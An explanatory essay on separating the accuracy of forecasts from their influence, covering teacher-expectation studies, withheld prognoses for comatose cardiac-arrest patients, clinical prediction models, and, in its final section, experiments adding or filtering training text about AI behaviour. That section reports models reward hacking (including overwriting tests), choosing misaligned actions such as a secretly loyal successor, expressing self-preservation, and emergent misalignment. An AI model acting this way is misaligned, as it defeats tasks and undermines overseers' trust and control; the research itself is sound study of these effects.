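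This probably happens because each student is left out of the average for the others. Suppose a teacher expects degrees for 6 of the 10 students in the survey. If she expects a particular student to finish college, the average for the others is 5 out of 9, or 56 percent. If she doesn't, it is 6 out of 9, or 67 percent. Among students with the same teacher, the average for the others is therefore the student's own forecast in reverse, and it carries all the accurate information in that forecast. Comparing students within a school has a weaker form of the same problem, because a school may have only a few teachers in the survey.

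The results fit this explanation. Among students who shared the same pair of teachers, the instrument gave estimates of 0.17 and 0.13, and ordinary regression gave 0.17 and 0.15. The instrument's F-statistic, which measures how well it predicts the teachers' forecasts, was implausibly high at over 1,500, when researchers usually hope for at least 10. If the instrument is mostly the original forecast in another form, its agreement with ordinary regression is not independent support.

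Another set of instruments came from behavior that differed between classes. When an English teacher described a student as passive, that teacher was 13 percentage points less likely to expect a degree, while the math teacher's forecast hardly changed. The researchers assume that being more passive in English than in math does not itself affect whether a student finishes college. These instruments gave estimates of 0.22 and 0.21, higher than those from ordinary regression.

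The assumption is doubtful, because a student who stops paying attention in English may learn less English. Passivity in one class is also a noisy measure of a student's general passivity, so the thermometer problem applies here too. And because the same teachers provide the forecasts and the reports of passivity, a teacher with a low opinion of a student may give both a pessimistic forecast and an unflattering description. Papageorge and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in both sets of instruments and treat them as checks on the main result.

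### Estimating the student's chances without the teacher

The most ambitious response statistically models the probability that each student would have finished college if teachers' errors had no effect. Researchers can't observe this probability, so they treat it as a latent variable and infer it from several imperfect measures. A teacher's bias is the forecast minus this probability. If a student has a 60 percent chance of finishing, a teacher who expects a degree (a forecast of 1) is too optimistic by 0.4, and one who does not (a forecast of 0) is too pessimistic by 0.6. The model then estimates how much these errors change the student's actual chance of finishing.

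This is the right comparison if the researchers can recover the probability. They infer it from the two forecasts, ninth-grade grades, and the two standardized tests, whose results the teachers did not see. For white students, having a teacher who expected a degree, rather than one who did not, raised completion by an estimated 18 percentage points for English teachers and 20 for math teachers. For black students, the estimates were 14 and 7 points, and the 7-point estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

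The model assumes that nothing that shapes the forecasts affects college completion directly, apart from the inferred probability and the grades. Suppose both teachers know that a student's parents have saved for college, which tests and grades barely reflect. They forecast that the student will complete a degree, and the student does. The model will tend to treat the teachers' knowledge as excessive optimism and attribute the degree to that optimism.

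One version of the model allows the two teachers' errors to be correlated. The estimated correlation is about 0.43, and the estimates of influence hardly change. Papageorge and colleagues interpret the correlation as the two teachers making similar mistakes about the same student. But shared knowledge about the student would produce the same correlation, and the model cannot distinguish between these explanations.

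A simpler version does without the tests and solves the thermometer problem, at the cost of other assumptions. It uses the number of years of education that each teacher expected:

influence = [covariance of Y and E₁ − covariance of Y and E₂] / [variance of E₁ − variance of E₂]

If neither teacher influences the outcome and their forecasts track ability equally closely, the two covariances are the same and the formula gives zero. If forecasts do influence the outcome, the teacher with noisier forecasts has the larger covariance, because that teacher's errors also affect the outcome. The estimate was 0.22 years of education for each additional year that a teacher expected, with a standard error of 0.06.

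The formula depends on a small difference between two very similar groups of teachers. English teachers' forecasts had a standard deviation of 2.23 years and math teachers' 2.09. Other estimates in the appendix imply that the two covariances were about 1.95 and 1.80. If English teachers' forecasts followed students' real prospects 7 or 8 percent more strongly than math teachers' did, accuracy could produce the whole estimate. According to the appendix, that difference is about 3 percent, which would account for roughly a quarter of the estimate. Some influence probably remains, but small errors in the comparison could easily change its estimated size.

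The latent-probability model also suggests that most teachers were too optimistic, and that white teachers were less optimistic about black students than about white students with the same chance of finishing college. This made white teachers' forecasts for black students more accurate on average. If optimism helps students finish college, more accurate forecasts could leave black students worse off, so training teachers only to predict correctly may not produce the best results.

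### Teachers who are optimistic about everyone

In 2021, Andrew Hill and Daniel Jones published a study of North Carolina schools with the same title as the German first-grade study, *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*. Their records cover third to eighth grade from 2007 to 2013, with about 2.5 million observations, each for one student in one subject in one year. The outcome is the score on a statewide multiple-choice test that teachers do not mark. Teachers rated each student's mastery of the subject on a four-level scale, from insufficient to superior.

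Hill and Jones studied what happens when a student moves between teachers who are generally more or less optimistic. They measured a teacher's optimism in a given year from the ratings that the teacher gave in all other years, estimating how far these were typically above or below what one would expect for those students. They adjusted for students' earlier scores, their lasting characteristics, their classmates, the combination of the student's and the teacher's race, and the teacher's value added, a measure of how much a teacher's students usually gain on tests. Because the instrument excludes the current year's ratings, including the student's own, it avoids the arithmetic problem in the college study.

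The study also used student fixed effects, which compare each student's results across years. If a girl has an optimistic math teacher in fourth grade and a pessimistic one in fifth, the model measures how much better she did in fourth grade than in fifth, relative to other students in those grades. Her family background and lasting ability cannot explain the difference because they are the same in both years. About 69 percent of students had at least one teacher above the median in optimism and one below it.

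Fixed effects cannot remove the influence of things that change from year to year. A child who misses months of school through illness will probably score lower, and the teacher will expect less of that child. The instrument avoids this problem because the child's illness does not affect how the teacher rated students in other years.

A student whose teacher was one standard deviation more optimistic received a rating about 0.1 levels higher. Dividing the difference in test scores by this difference in ratings gives an effect of 0.067 standard deviations per rating level. One standard deviation of the ratings is about 0.8 levels, so the effect is about 0.05 in the units most path models use. This is below Jussim's typical range but close to his weighted average of 0.07.

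The average effect mainly describes students near the border between two levels, whose rating depends on which teacher they get. These students were more often poor or nonwhite than other students and had lower earlier scores. Hill and Jones found no clear difference in the effect by race, family income or earlier achievement, which does not support the idea that expectations matter more for disadvantaged students or low achievers.

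### Testing the optimism measure

If optimism is a trait of the teacher, and students' own characteristics do not affect whether they get an optimistic teacher, the optimism of a student's teacher this year should not predict that of the student's teacher next year. Hill and Jones found that a simple measure, adjusted only for subject, grade and year, failed this test, with a correlation of 0.44 between the two teachers' optimism. A likely reason is that teachers at a school with strong students all give high ratings. The correlation was −0.06 for the main measure, which used the full adjustments. Unlike the main measure, the simple one was also strongly related to value added.

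Estimating the same effect for next year's teacher also tests the results. That teacher cannot have affected this year's score, so any apparent effect must come from something else. The table compares the estimates for this year's and next year's teachers, in standard deviations of test scores per level of expectation.

| Teacher and controls | Ordinary regression | Optimism instrument |
|---|---|---|
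| This year's teacher, only subject, grade and year | 0.837 | 0.086 |
| This year's teacher, also last year's score | 0.281 | 0.019 |
| This year's teacher, student fixed effects instead | 0.076 | 0.075 |
| This year's teacher, also teacher and classmates | 0.074 | 0.067 |
| Next year's teacher, same controls as the row above | 0.070 | 0.008 |

The main instrument passes this test fairly well. Its estimate for next year's teacher is about an eighth of its estimate for this year's teacher and is not significant at the 5 percent level. The simple version of the instrument gave an estimate of 0.093 for next year's teacher, which shows that a poor instrument does not protect against bias.

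Ordinary regression performs badly. It gives almost the same estimate for the expectation of a teacher the student has not yet had as for that of the current teacher. This may be partly because next year's teacher knows this year's score, so the score affects the expectation. Unmeasured changes in the student could also be responsible.

This makes it hard to interpret the close match between 0.074 and 0.067. Hill and Jones take the match as a sign that student fixed effects remove most of the bias from ordinary regression. If so, the same regression should find an effect of 0.070 for next year's teacher only if knowledge of this year's score accounts for nearly all of that effect. The match could be a coincidence, so the evidence for influence has to come from the instrument.

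The second row is another reason for caution, because it shows that the conclusion depends on the student fixed effects. When the researchers controlled for last year's score but left out the fixed effects, the estimate was only 0.019, too small to distinguish from zero. If optimism were as good as random, the instrument should give similar estimates whichever student characteristics they control for.

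### When the teachers gave their ratings

Teachers rated their students just after the test, before seeing the scores. By then they had watched the students learn all year, so a rating may partly reflect the achievement it is supposed to have caused. This is a serious problem for ordinary regression, but the instrument largely avoids it because it is based on ratings of other students in other years.

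The timing still affects the size of the estimate. Suppose an optimistic teacher starts the year with expectations 0.2 levels higher than an average teacher's, and experience with the students reduces the gap to 0.1 by the time of the test. The researchers see only the 0.1 gap, so they divide by that. Dividing by 0.2 instead would halve the estimated effect from 0.067 to about 0.034 per level.

The roughly 3 percent of students who had the same teacher two years in a row offer a partial check, because the teacher's rating at the end of the first year is an early expectation for the second. For these students, a rating one level higher went with a score 0.18 standard deviations higher a year later. The standard error was 0.10, so the true figure could be between about zero and almost 0.4. For students who moved to a different teacher, the previous teacher's expectation had no effect the following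 year, which is consistent with earlier findings that expectation effects fade.

### What else optimistic teachers might do

The instrument must affect scores only through expectations, but optimistic teachers may also differ in how they teach. They might explain things more patiently or run livelier lessons for reasons unrelated to their expectations. Hill and Jones guard against this by adjusting for teachers' value added, graduate degrees and qualification test scores.

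Even a small remaining difference in teaching would matter, because the direct link between optimism and test scores is tiny. A teacher who is one standard deviation more optimistic raises scores by only 0.098 × 0.067, or less than 0.007 standard deviations. The estimate of 0.067 is about ten times as large because it is this effect divided by a change in ratings of about a tenth of a level, which also multiplies any error by about ten. If a one-standard-deviation improvement in some unmeasured teaching skill raised scores by 0.1 standard deviations (an invented figure), a correlation of 0.07 between that skill and optimism would produce the whole result.

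The future-teacher test cannot detect this problem, because next year's teacher has not yet taught the student, so neither that teacher's optimism nor better lessons can have helped. The test can only show that certain kinds of students get optimistic teachers.

Adjusting for teachers' value added can also hide the influence of their expectations. If high expectations improve learning, optimistic teachers will have higher value added partly because of their optimism, and the adjustment removes that part of their effect.

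The measure may also capture how generously teachers use the rating scale. Two teachers may believe the same thing about a student, but one may tick "superior" more readily. Generous ratings alone should not raise scores on a statewide test, but they would make differences in ratings a poor guide to differences in belief. The effect of a real change in belief could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.067 per level.

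### Managers and cashiers

The same logic works outside schools if chance decides who supervises whom. In a 2017 study of French grocery stores, Glover, Pallais and Pariente compared minority cashiers working under managers who were more or less biased against minorities. According to Hill and Jones, the cashiers were assigned to managers close to randomly, and minority cashiers put in less effort under the more biased ones. A manager who expected little of these workers would then have seen that expectation confirmed.

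Near-random assignment is an advantage over the North Carolina study, which had to rely on statistical adjustments to make students with different teachers comparable. The weakness is that the researchers measured belief with an Implicit Association Test, which records how quickly people associate a group with positive or negative ideas. Papageorge and colleagues point out that this test, unlike their own data, does not record an expectation about an outcome. A manager's dislike could discourage a cashier even if the manager had no opinion about how well the cashier would work. The comparison can therefore show that biased managers lower performance, but not how much of the effect comes from their expectations.

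## Comparing disclosed forecasts with withheld ones

Optimistic teachers and biased managers may differ from their colleagues in more than their expectations, which makes their effects hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid comparing people with different expectations by leaving each forecast unchanged and varying who sees it. If nobody who deals with the target knows the forecast, it cannot change the outcome, so any predictive success reflects accuracy. If the forecast predicts better when people see it, the difference reflects influence.

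In a school, for example, last year's teachers could write a forecast for each student. Researchers could then pass a randomly chosen half of the forecasts to this year's teachers and seal the rest. In the earlier notation, regressing the outcome on the forecast gives these slopes:

sealed forecasts: c·r(E,X) + d·r(E,U)

disclosed forecasts: b + c·r(E,X) + d·r(E,U)

Subtracting the slope for withheld forecasts from the slope for disclosed ones leaves b, the effect of passing a forecast on, whether or not the new teachers believe it. The researchers don't have to measure X or U. With the earlier invented numbers, the slopes would be 0.42 and 0.57, a difference of 0.15 that would take roughly 1,000 students to detect.

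Unlike random assignment of false expectations, this design uses the forecasts people actually make and estimates accuracy and influence together. But it requires a forecaster who does not also interact with the target. A teacher who forecasts her own students' results, for example, cannot have those forecasts withheld from her.

### A worthless test that looks powerful

Most of the evidence on withheld forecasts comes from medicine. Many cardiac arrest patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Doctors test these patients' brains to predict whether they will recover, and often withdraw life support if the outlook is poor.

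Suppose a worthless test flags 50 of 100 such patients at random as hopeless, and 40 percent of the 100 would survive with continued treatment. Doctors withdraw life support from 80 percent of the flagged patients, and those 40 patients die. The doctors continue treating everyone else, including the other 10 flagged patients, 4 of whom survive. The last column of the table gives the false-positive rate, which is the share of survivors whom the test had flagged.

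| | Survival, flagged | Survival, not flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors see the results | 4 of 50 (8%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Doctors do not see the results | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Doctors see the results, and researchers leave out withdrawn patients | 4 of 10 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |

Withholding the results shows that the test has no predictive value and that disclosing them causes 16 additional deaths. When doctors see the results, the test appears accurate because unflagged patients are five times as likely to survive as flagged patients. If doctors withdrew life support from every flagged patient, none of those patients would survive, and the test would have a false-positive rate of zero despite predicting nothing.

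Withdrawing treatment does not always change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that transform the outcome from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. Of the 40 patients whose treatment the doctors stopped, 16 would have lived and 24 would have died anyway. Nobody at the bedside can tell the two groups apart. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* illustrates this with Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma whose doctors and family agree to stop treatment. Their decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

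### Patients in a coma after cardiac arrest

In *Serum neuron-specific enolase as predictor of outcome in comatose cardiac-arrest survivors*, a study of 97 patients, 93 percent of deaths followed a decision to withdraw treatment. Patients' tests included the SSEP, which checks whether the cortex responds to stimulation of a nerve in the wrist. Among patients for whom doctors decided to withdraw treatment, median survival was 4 days for those with a bad SSEP result and 13 days for those with a good one. Doctors may have acted sooner on bad results, but the patients with bad results may also have been sicker.

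*SSEP retains its value as predictor of poor outcome following cardiac arrest* cites two reviews, covering 87 studies and more than 5,000 patients, in which a missing SSEP response on both sides of the brain had no false positives. Both reviews warn that the result may itself have led doctors to stop treatment. *Serial measurement of neuron specific enolase improves prognostication in cardiac arrest patients* offers a common defense of NSE, a blood marker of nerve cell damage, which is that doctors never rely on one test. But the doctors in that study saw the NSE levels and considered them along with other findings, so a high level could still have tipped a decision.

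Expert opinion suggests that there could be many mistaken withdrawals of life support. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 38 specialists reviewed 1,431 patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, and judged that 913 of them (64 percent) had had some chance of recovery. These are judgments rather than observed outcomes, and that chance may have been small. The specialists also formed their expectations partly in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment.

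In a German study, *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) could not withhold test results, because the tests were part of routine care. They instead excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support within 28 days. This left 101 people who were still in a coma three days after the arrest. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome, ranging from full recovery to moderate disability.

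Early test results sometimes wrongly predicted a poor outcome. In the first week, 5 of 29 patients who later did well had no pupil and corneal reflexes, and 2 of 19 had a highly abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. By the end of the second week, these figures had fallen to 1 of 33 and 0 of 20. One patient had two bad results in the first week, none in the second, and a good outcome. If doctors had stopped treatment after the first week, that patient's death would have made the prediction look correct.

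None of the 16 patients with at least two bad results by day 14 did well, though with so few patients, the true rate of good outcomes could be as high as about 20 percent. Goetze and colleagues emphasize that the false-positive rate was zero, but as the last row of the table above shows, leaving out patients whose treatment was withdrawn doesn't correct that rate, because the flagged patients who might have recovered are missing from the data. It does correct the survival rate among flagged patients, provided that those still receiving treatment are typical.

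To address this, the researchers compared 39 excluded patients with the rest. Among the excluded patients, 48 percent had no SSEP response, compared with 7 percent of those who did badly under continued care and none of those who did well. Goetze and colleagues argue that if doctors had been giving up on patients who could recover, the excluded patients would have looked more like those who recovered. But if bad results lead doctors to withdraw treatment, bad results will be common among patients whose treatment was withdrawn, even when the test is worthless. In the invented example, the test flagged all 40 of these patients and only 10 of the other 60.

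Better evidence for accuracy comes from the patients whose treatment continued. By day 14, the EEG was highly abnormal in 24 of the 55 patients who did badly and in none of the 20 who did well. A worthless test would give similar proportions in both groups. But the doctors knew these results and could have treated some patients less intensively after the first 28 days.

Goetze and colleagues also cite a South Korean registry and the Italian ProNeCA study, in which local practice rather than study design limited self-fulfilling predictions. The Italian doctors did not withdraw life support. Neither study found a false positive for any recommended pair of tests. Where nobody withdraws treatment, a worthless test would wrongly predict a poor outcome for many survivors, so these results are hard to explain unless the tests are accurate. Together, the studies suggest that combinations of bad results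 are mostly accurate, but that doctors who act on a single early result risk making a wrong prediction come true.

### Prediction models that harm patients and stay accurate

Hospitals increasingly use statistical models to decide whom to treat, and often judge these models by how well they predict. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can make patients worse off and still predict as well as before, or even better.

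In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the patients who gain nothing and stops treating those who would benefit.

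Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two groups are the same size and that 60 percent of slow-tumor patients survive with or without radiotherapy. Among fast-tumor patients, 40 percent survive with radiotherapy and 20 percent without it. The usual measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.60 before the hospital starts using the model and 0.71 afterward. The model seems to have improved because more of the patients it rated poorly now die for lack of treatment.

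The proof covers a simple case with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found such harmful models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

The reverse can happen too. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them an effective drug, their risk falls toward everyone else's and the AUC drops. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might abandon it even though it had helped prevent heart attacks.

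Calibration, which compares predicted and actual rates, reveals influence better. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40 percent survival for fast-tumor patients, but only 20 percent survive after the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it cannot have changed anyone's chances, so its forecasts are accurate but useless for deciding whom to treat.

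Comparing outcomes before and after is still risky, because other treatments may change at the same time. The paper therefore recommends a trial that gives randomly selected caregivers access to the model. The difference in average outcomes shows whether access helps patients. If the hospital also stores the predictions withheld from the other caregivers, researchers can compare the two slopes and separate accuracy from influence. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that large data sets might let researchers identify decisions that doctors made without AI predictions. But unless access was random, those decisions may come from different hospitals or involve different kinds of patients.

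Rigid rules make even this comparison impossible. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to rule out ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of them, nobody would notice, because no such patient would receive it.

### Forecasts that a formula computes

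A formula, unlike a teacher, uses only the facts entered into it, so researchers who have those facts (X) can control for everything behind its forecast (E). But if E is an exact function of X, everyone with the same X gets the same forecast, so controlling for X leaves no variation in E.

In the path model, suppose that E rises in an exact straight line with X, so that r(X,E) is 1 and r(E,Y) equals r(X,Y). The formula for the path then becomes

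b = [r(E,Y) − r(X,Y)] / (1 − 1) = 0/0

If the true equation is Y = 0.15·E + 0.6·X and E equals X, the data show only that Y = 0.75·X. The influence of E on Y could be 0, 0.75 or any other number, and more data would not narrow the range.

In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) give the example of a lender who charges higher interest to people with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. They prove that, in general, the effect of a forecast cannot be recovered from data like the lender's without further assumptions, and describe three situations in which it can.

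If the lender adds a random amount to each forecast before using it, people with the same X receive different forecasts by chance, and the resulting differences in outcome are due to the forecasts' influence. Some organizations already add noise to protect privacy. The method works only for forecasts that the noise could have produced, so researchers can't use small amounts of noise to study large changes. Small amounts of noise also require more data. With an influence of 0.15 and standardized variables, researchers would need about 1,400 people if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, but about 35,000 if it were 0.1. Adding noise also means charging some people more interest at random, which regulators may not allow.

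Many systems turn a score into a category, such as "high risk" for scores above 30. Applicants who score 29.9 and 30.1 are almost identical but get different labels. If the default rate rises smoothly with the score except for a jump from 20 to 26 percent at the cutoff, the label has added about 6 percentage points. This comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, estimates the label's effect near the cutoff. To apply that estimate to everyone, researchers must assume that the label has the same effect regardless of a person's other characteristics.

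**Nonlinear forecast with a linear direct effect.** Suppose that X's direct effect on the outcome Y is linear, but the forecast is E = X² + X. If the data show that Y = 0.2·X² + 0.9·X, the X² term must come from the forecast, so the forecast's influence is 0.2 and the direct effect of X is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. This is the most fragile of the three, because if X has a curved direct effect, the calculation attributes that curve to the forecast.

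Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on American census data with simulated effects of prediction. When one of the conditions held, a model that included the forecast as an input could predict what would happen under a new forecasting formula. When none held, the model wrongly attributed the whole outcome to the forecast and predicted less accurately than a model that left the forecast out. Because the researchers simulated the effects, the tests show that the method works when its assumptions are true, but they don't show that real lending meets those assumptions. The method also assumes that one person's forecast does not affect anyone else's outcome, and it requires a record of the forecasts that organizations used, which public data sets seldom include.

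### When the reasons are already public

When a forecast is withheld, doctors can still act on the facts behind it. *The prognostic value of gray-white-matter ratio in cardiac arrest patients* studied 111 patients using a measure from brain scans that falls when the brain swells. The researchers calculated it afterward, so no doctor knew it during treatment. But the doctors had the radiologists' reports, and reports of swelling influenced their decisions. The hospital reduced the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy by continuing treatment until day seven unless a patient was brain-dead. The 2023 *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* rate even studies that hid the test from doctors as having a moderate risk of this bias.

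Suppose the worthless test in the invented example only restates something visible on a scan, and doctors already treat that sign as hopeless. They will withdraw life support from the same patients whether or not they see the test result. Survival will be 8 percent among flagged patients and 40 percent among the rest in both groups, so disclosure will appear to make no difference. A researcher would conclude that the test is highly accurate, when the doctors' shared belief produced the whole gap.

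Withholding a forecast measures only what that forecast adds to what people already believe. To measure the effect of the belief itself, researchers must also hide the reasons for it or prevent anyone from acting on it, for example by having hospitals continue treatment for every patient whatever the forecast. Researchers can rarely hide reasons that are already widely known, such as published predictions in AI training data.

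## Experiments that change what an AI model reads about AI

A developer can leave published predictions about AI out of one model's training data, or add more of them to another's. Comparing the two models tests whether the predictions influence the behavior they describe. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, proposed experiments of this kind in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). He argued that a powerful model becomes more likely to adopt bad goals when it learns to predict a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure existing models first, then compare remedies on a small scale, and finally try them at an AI company, continuing only if each step gave positive results.

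One commenter, Raemon, expected a highly capable AI to rediscover such behavior by itself, whatever its training data left out. TurnTrout replied that he was concerned about a model's tendency to deceive, not its knowledge of deception. He thinks text in which AIs deceive people may strengthen that tendency, which a model can lack even if it knows about deception.

Another commenter, Bronson Schoen, questioned some evidence from influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a model's output. When a model wrote that it preferred to keep running, the most influential document was a script featuring HAL 9000, the disobedient computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But the second most influential was a story about an exhausted man facing a snake, with no AI in it. A model could therefore learn self-preservation, like blackmail, from stories about people.

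### Training text as a planted expectation

Adding documents about AI to a model's training data is like telling a teacher that certain students are about to improve quickly. The experimenter decides what the documents claim, so if two models' training differs only in these documents, any difference in the models' behavior is due to the documents' influence or to chance. Researchers can also give a model unfavorable expectations, which most researchers avoided giving teachers for ethical reasons.

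In the classroom experiments, the teacher holds the expectation and passes it on to students through teaching, whereas a model reads the predictions about AI directly. The model is therefore both perceiver and target, like the drinkers in the balanced placebo study. The unit of assignment also differs. A model can answer thousands of questions, but all the answers come from one training run, just as all the students in a class share one teacher.

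### Whether models act on descriptions

This kind of influence requires a model to apply something it read in training when the prompt does not repeat it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can do this. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on a small set of texts describing seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. The texts gave no examples of the chatbots' answers. The researchers then named a chatbot in a prompt and asked how it would respond to a question.

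When the training data described each chatbot in 300 different ways, GPT-3 responded as described 17 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before fine-tuning. Repeating a single description 300 times had no clear effect. The results are averages over three training runs.

The models recalled descriptions of chatbots more easily than they acted on them. Even the smallest models learned to recall what each chatbot did, but larger ones were better at behaving as described. Similarly, a teacher in a classroom experiment may remember the planted news about a student during a belief check without having treated that student differently. Berglund and colleagues also gave a model conflicting descriptions from two invented news sources. It learned to repeat the descriptions from the source that other training text confirmed more often, but early experiments on whether it would also act on them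 were inconclusive.

A description can also affect what a model learns later, by leading it to try behavior that training then rewards. In a further experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score. They asked a smaller model to write movie reviews as Pangolin, and gave up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 points for answering in German. Models that had read about Pangolin soon tried German, and after 500 training steps they used it 88 percent of the time. They then tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. Models that had not read about Pangolin never discovered the extra points.

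### Documents about reward hacking

Anthropic researchers applied the same idea to reward hacking, a form of misbehavior in which a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as changing the test that checks a program instead of writing a correct program. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study from January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues used a language model to write two sets of documents, one describing a Claude that never hacks its rewards and the other a Claude that always does so when it can. The documents discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. Both sets used related terms about equally often, so vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain a difference in their effects.

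The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other and gave them tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known problems. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking was 4.7 percent before this training, 9.1 percent after training on the documents in which Claude hacks, and 3.5 percent after training on those in which it does not. The corresponding rates in Claude Haiku, a smaller model, were 4.1, 7.2 and 2.9 percent. In one other model, the documents in which Claude hacks did not increase hacking, and in another, those in which it never hacks did not reduce it.

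Another language model judged the answers, partly by loose criteria such as whether a text used pretentious language. A programming task was a stricter measure. After a little further training in answer format, the Haiku model that had read that Claude hacks tried to overwrite the test in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for the model without added documents. It was the only model that ever succeeded in overwriting the test.

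More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to about zero. Some smaller effects remained, such as more flattery of users' political views, but they varied with the kind of post-training. Hidden effects may also have survived. When Hu and colleagues trained some models on tasks that rewarded cheating, all cheated more, but those that had read that Claude cheats were much more likely to reason explicitly about earning rewards.

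Besides changing the models' expectations about Claude, the documents made claims about Anthropic's training tasks. Some claimed that the tasks were easy to cheat on and that cheating was the most efficient way to earn rewards, while others claimed that the tasks were secure and that honest work earned the most reward. A model that cared only about rewards would have reason to act on those claims whatever it had read about Claude's character. The results therefore show that the documents influenced behavior, but not how much of the effect came from the prediction that Claude would misbehave.

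### Four models with different reading

Tice and colleagues took the experiment back to pretraining, where models read most of what they learn about AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is small by current standards. All four had nearly the same amount of pretraining and midtraining, but the text about AI differed:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary text, including whatever it contained about AI.
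- For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents about AI with a blocklist of words and phrases.
- The misalignment model learned from ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems choose harmful or deceptive actions.
- The alignment model learned from ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems face similar choices and act well.

The invented documents made up about 1 percent of the text for the last two models.

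The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The second choice is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers want. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from AI safety texts. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind, describing AIs in similar situations. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

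The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Model | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment text added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment text added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and they also improved answers to questions they did not cover. The documents about misbehaving AI made answers slightly worse on the questions they covered and no worse on the others. Removing text about AI improved answers to both sets of questions, but much less than adding the documents about well-behaved AI did.

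A model choosing at random would give the misaligned answer half the time. The unfiltered model was fairly close to that rate, and the misalignment model's 51 percent could mean it had hardly any preference between the options.

### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also tested whether it matters when a model reads the documents. Some models read them only during midtraining, and others read them after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens of training, half of it invented documents. Both groups read about 500 million tokens of these documents, a tenth or less of what the models in the first table read. The next table gives the share of misaligned choices on questions with matching documents, before and after post-training.

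| Invented documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered | 45% | 35% |
| None, filtered | 31% | 31% |
| Misalignment, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misalignment, midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misalignment, after midtraining | 74% | 46% |
| Alignment, throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Alignment, midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Alignment, after midtraining | 1% | 15% |

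Before post-training, a small amount of text near the end of training had a larger effect than ten times as much spread throughout. The late documents also affected questions they did not cover, where misaligned choices rose from 40 to 68 percent after misalignment text and fell to less than 1 percent after alignment text.

After post-training, the model that had read misalignment text throughout did better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training, as other researchers have found with toxic text. But models that read the same kind of text late did worse than the unfiltered model. Most real AI discourse is scattered through pretraining, so the model that read misalignment text throughout is the closer comparison, and it showed no lasting harm from the additional text.

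The benefit of alignment text lasted better. When the researchers instructed the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read alignment text throughout made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. The team then trained the models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions to see whether ordinary further training would bring back their earlier tendencies. The models mostly kept their post-training rates. The team had first reported the opposite from a smaller test, but dropped the claim when the larger test did not support it.

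All four main models, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs, still became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. This spread of bad behavior from a narrow topic is called emergent misalignment, and the alignment text did not consistently reduce it.

### One training run for each condition

Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, at a cost of about $35,000 each. The standard errors they report, mostly 1 or 2 percentage points, come from asking the questions with eight different prompts. These errors reflect how much the results vary with the wording and the order of the options, but not how much they would vary if the model were retrained.

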